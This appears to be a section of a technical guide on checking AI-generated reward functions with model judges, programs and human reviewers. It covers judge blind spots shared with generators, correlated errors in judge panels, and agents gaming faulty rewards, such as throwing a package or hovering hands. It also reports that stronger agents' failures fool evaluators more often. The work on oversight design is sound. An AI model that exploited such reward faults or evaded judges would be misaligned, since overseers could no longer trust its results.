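Awuni and colleagues' design could be adapted to measure the blind spots a judge shares with a generator from its own model family. Generators from two families, A and B, would each write a set of reward functions, and people would identify the faults using the code, simulator tests and videos of trained agents. A judge from each family would then review both sets with the same evidence. Suppose judge A misses 50% of generator A's faults and judge B misses 35% of them. Judge A could share a blind spot with generator A, or it could be a worse judge overall. But if judge A misses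 fewer of generator B's faults than judge B does, a difference in overall ability can't explain both results.

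## Making the check more independent of the generator

The easiest remedy for shared mistakes is to send the judge's prompt to a model from another family, which costs about the same. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that switching families matters more for reasoning models. In the two Qwen families they examined, training in reasoning made models better at checking other families' solutions but reduced the benefit of checking their own.

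The name of a judge's model family is a poor guide to how it behaves, though. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested judges on finding the step where a language agent's run went wrong. GPT-6 Luna agreed with GPT-5.5 on 24 of 57 runs, but with GPT-6.1 Sol on only 14. In ten successful runs by a second agent, two GPT-6 judges reported a mistake every time, while GPT-5.5 did so in three. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, compared several judges with human graders on 128 runs. Neither larger judges nor same-family judges agreed better with the human graders.

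A designer should choose a judge by testing it on faults the generator has made in the past. Planted faults can rule out a weak judge, but they may not reveal a blind spot that the judge shares with the generator. Twenty or thirty of the generator's faults from earlier projects, labelled, would be enough to expose a judge that misses most of them.

### Several judges at once

A panel of judges helps only as far as their errors differ. Statisticians express this as an effective number of judges,

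n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

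The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but a designer needs correct answers to identify the best member. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't help. The effective number fell to 1.9 because those judges tended to fail on the same hard questions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on two sets of paired answers, RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF. The judges had to pick the better answer in each pair:

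| Panel | Effective number of judges, RewardBench | Average judge, RewardBench | Majority vote, RewardBench | Average judge, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority vote, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models, including those three | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% | 68% | 67.3% |
| The same six plus five small open models | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

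A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 92% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time. The three leading models reached 93.3%, missing most of the gain expected from independent judges, even though they came from different companies.

Adding small open models made the panel's errors more independent but also added weaker votes. In Hossain and colleagues' results, the mixed panel had the highest majority-vote accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the three leading models did better on RewardBench. The statement in their introduction that the mixed panel had the highest accuracy therefore does not hold for RewardBench.

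A designer checking reward code can send back any function that at least one judge flags, rather than use a majority vote. Suppose two judges each miss 30% of faulty reward functions and wrongly flag 15% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 9% of the faulty functions and wrongly flags 28% of the sound ones. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the pair misses about 20% and wrongly flags 21%. Even then, the second judge catches about a third of the faulty functions the first misses, and a few more model calls cost very little compared with training an agent on a faulty reward.

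*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a panel of judges cannot use its own scores to detect a mistake that all its members share. If three judges all give a thrown package 0.8, the throw may deserve 0.8, or it may deserve 0.3 and all three may overrate it by 0.5. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence can show which case is true.

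Afrin and Shihab also had judges pick the best of up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. A panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and it overrated its choice less. None of the weighting schemes they tried clearly beat a plain average of the five scores. The model writing the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so the result may not hold for a more capable generator.

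### What to hide from the judge

A judge that reads the reward's code or logged values can pick up the reward's mistakes. A judge that watches video without seeing either can't pick up mistakes this way, but its criticism is less useful. It can report that the robot's hands never touched the package, but not which term rewarded the robot anyway. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar distinction between ranking reward functions, for which a single score is often enough, and explaining a failure, which takes richer evidence, such as video or the value of each component. For example, Eureka's loop worked less well when GPT-4 didn't see the component values.

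None of the experiments on generated rewards described so far tests the same judge on the same videos with and without the reward's values, so the benefit of hiding those values is plausible but unmeasured.

The designer can hide the reward's values from the judge and still give it other numbers. The judge in the Gran Turismo study agreed with human experts much more often when it had the game's data as well as video. Raw positions, speeds and contact forces are safer evidence than a reward component called "hand contact", which may actually measure distance. A physics simulator has to compute contacts to move objects, so the designer can often record them even if the reward code can't access them. These records still depend on correct labels, so a person should check a few against the video.

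The designer can get most of the benefits of both withholding the reward code and showing it by calling the judge twice. In the first call, the judge gives a verdict from the instruction, the video and the raw state data, and the software saves it. In the second, the judge also sees the reward code and the component values and explains what caused the behaviour, but it cannot change the verdict.

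Suppose a robot leans on the package with its hands hovering 10 centimetres behind it. The formula in RDA's revised code would give each hand a contact score of about 0.6. A judge that sees this score first might report weak but real contact. Asking for the verdict before showing the score takes one more model call, but it lets a judge that answered "no contact" notice the disagreement and conclude that the term measures closeness rather than contact.

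### Programs for whatever they can measure

In *iOSWorld*, the judge made no errors when checking whether an agent had performed a particular tap or swipe. It was wrong on 13% to 16% of criteria that involved meaning, such as whether a summary was correct. For a robot, the nearest equivalents of a tap are facts such as the package's final position or the number of steps with both hands touching it, which a short program can check without a model.

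*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares programs, a model judge and a combination of the two. Its system, Agent World Model, trains language agents in simulated applications such as online shops. GPT-5 wrote 1,000 of these applications, each with a database. For every task, it also wrote a program that compares the database before and after the agent's work.

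The researchers trained agents of three sizes on 526 of the applications, using three ways of deciding the reward. In the model-only version, a language model decided it from the record of what the agent did. In the code-only version, a program decided it from the changes in the database and the agent's final answer. In the combined version, GPT-5 decided it from the program's findings and the record. The table gives scores in per cent on three outside benchmarks: BFCLv3, τ²-bench and MCP-Universe.

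| Agent size (parameters) | Check during training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, four attempts | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Model only | 51.9 | 15.7 | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| | Code only | 55.7 | 14.9 | 32.0 | 6.2 |
| | Combined | 64.5 | 22.6 | 43.9 | 6.7 |
| 8 billion | Model only | 55.5 | 26.4 | 52.5 | 10.6 |
| | Code only | 60.0 | 29.6 | 52.9 | 5.6 |
| | Combined | 65.9 | 33.5 | 55.4 | 11.2 |
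| 14 billion | Model only | 65.4 | 31.0 | 55.8 | 10.6 |
| | Code only | 65.0 | 29.5 | 53.6 | 8.4 |
| | Combined | 70.2 | 39.0 | 57.2 | 12.3 |

The combined check was best in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Wang, Xu and colleagues say that code alone improved on the model alone, but it did so in only 4 of the 12. They explain that the programs could be brittle, for example when an application failed to record a change properly. Part of the combined check's lead may come from its ability to give a small reward for partial success, which the code-only check could not do.

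GPT-5 both wrote the programs and acted as the judge in the combined check, so the programs and the judgments could share mistakes. The agents still improved on benchmarks that GPT-5 had not written, which is better evidence than a high score from GPT-5 would have been. The judging cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 runs, or less than 0.2 cents per run.

In a separate test, GPT-5.1 judged 100 runs five times each and changed its verdict on 9.2% of them, compared with 18.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for an open Qwen model. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake all five times.

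Agent World Model's setting is quite different from robot control. A database records every change an agent makes, and an order either exists or doesn't, whereas a robot's state changes continuously and no field records whether it pushed a package "smoothly". The judge in Agent World Model also supplied the training reward, so its errors reached the agent more directly than those of a judge that only checks reward code.

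When a program and a judge disagree, the designer needs a rule for which one to follow. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the program overrule the judge on things it can check exactly. The judge rates the quality of code from 0 to 1, but a syntax error replaces the rating with −0.5. For the package task, a contact record could overrule the judge on whether both hands touched the box, while the judge would decide whether the push looked smooth.

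### Giving the generator less to get wrong

Potential-based shaping, introduced in the first section, reduces the number of faults a judge has to find. A person writes the main reward, which can be very simple, and the generator writes only the potential Φ(s), a number for how promising state s is. Fixed, tested code computes the extra reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for each move from s to s′.

As the first section explained, the potentials in between cancel when these rewards are discounted and added up. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, the extra rewards from state s onwards therefore add up to −Φ(s). Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected total the agent can get from the main reward after taking action a in state s. With shaping, this becomes

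Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action available in s loses the same amount, so the best action stays the same. This is why Ng, Harada and Russell could prove in 1999 that the extra reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and a robot moves from a state with potential 0.5 to one with potential 0.6, then back again. It gets 0.094 for the first step and −0.105 for the second, for a total of about −0.01 after discounting. Standing still for two steps gives exactly the same total, so the robot gains nothing by pacing.

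The proof doesn't protect against a bad main reward. In the earlier box example, a reward of 1 for every step with the box at the target gives a throw 80 and a push 40, without discounting. If the starting state has a potential of 0.3, shaping changes these totals to 79.7 and 39.7, so the throw still scores higher. If the main reward counts arrival only when both hands stayed on the box while it moved, the throw gets 0 before shaping. No potential, however badly the generator writes it, can then make the throw the better choice.

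A judge can therefore focus on the main reward, which may be only a few lines long, although a poor potential can still slow training. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* also lists shaping that continues after a run ends among the faults of generated code, which is a good reason to let fixed code handle the end of each run.

### Where to use people

People provide the outside evidence that a panel of models lacks, but their time is limited. They should review some randomly chosen cases that passed every check, as well as cases on which the judges disagree. In Kohli's experiment, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 questions, and these included about 90% of the panel's errors. But the panel was also wrong on 9.1% of the questions on which all nine judges agreed, and a designer who reviewed only disagreements would miss those errors.

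The designer also needs to repeat the sample as the agents improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested 15 automatic evaluators on recorded runs and found that all of them tended to accept more failures from stronger agents. The 14 evaluators based on language models accepted an average of 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. A capable agent's failures probably look more like successes, so a miss rate measured on early agents may be too low for later ones.

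Human labels are also useful for choosing judges. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to choose between ways of combining votes, and often ended up with a plain majority. A small project will rarely have 100 labelled reward functions, but it can collect labels over several rounds.

### A plan for eight reward functions

Suppose a generator has written eight reward functions for pushing a box to a target with both hands. The designer could check them as follows:

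| When | Who checks | What the checker sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Software | The code and a set of simulator states | Nothing |
| Before training | Judge from another family | The instruction, descriptions of the variables and the code, first without its comments and then with them | The generator's explanation |
| Before training | Software, using a person's ranking | Twelve recordings, including a scripted throw and a robot with hovering hands | Nothing |
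| After training | Programs approved by a person | Positions, speeds and contact forces | The reward's values |
| After training | Video judge, from a third family if possible | The instruction, video and raw state data | The reward code and its values |
| After training | A person | The instruction and video | All verdicts, until the person has given one |
| After the verdicts | Any capable model, including the generator | Everything | Nothing |

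Much of the human work comes before training. A person decides what "with both hands" means, approves the programmed tests and ranks the recordings. The generator shouldn't write the tests without review, because it could misread the task the same way in both the reward and the tests.

Suppose the checks before training reject four of the eight reward functions. One divides by zero, two give the throw the highest total, and one rewards the robot for resting its hands on the box. The designer trains agents on the other four and, to test the checks, on one rejected function that runs. If that fifth agent pushes the box properly, the checks may be rejecting sound reward functions. One such case is weak evidence, but repeating the test over several batches provides more.

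Training five agents instead of eight saves about 18 to 27 hours of computing at the rate Lee and colleagues estimated for RDA.

Each agent then makes five recorded runs from different starting positions. The programs and the video judge check all 25 runs. The judge first marks each run as "pass", "fail" or "can't tell". It then compares the agents that passed, seeing each pair in both orders. The person watches two randomly chosen runs per agent, plus any run on which the programs and the judge disagree.

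The designer trains the winner again with new random seeds and records five runs, because its scores in the comparison are probably too high. The person watches all five. If one shows a new trick, such as kicking the box while the hands rest on top, that run joins the twelve recordings, and the next batch of reward functions has to rank it correctly before any agent trains on them.
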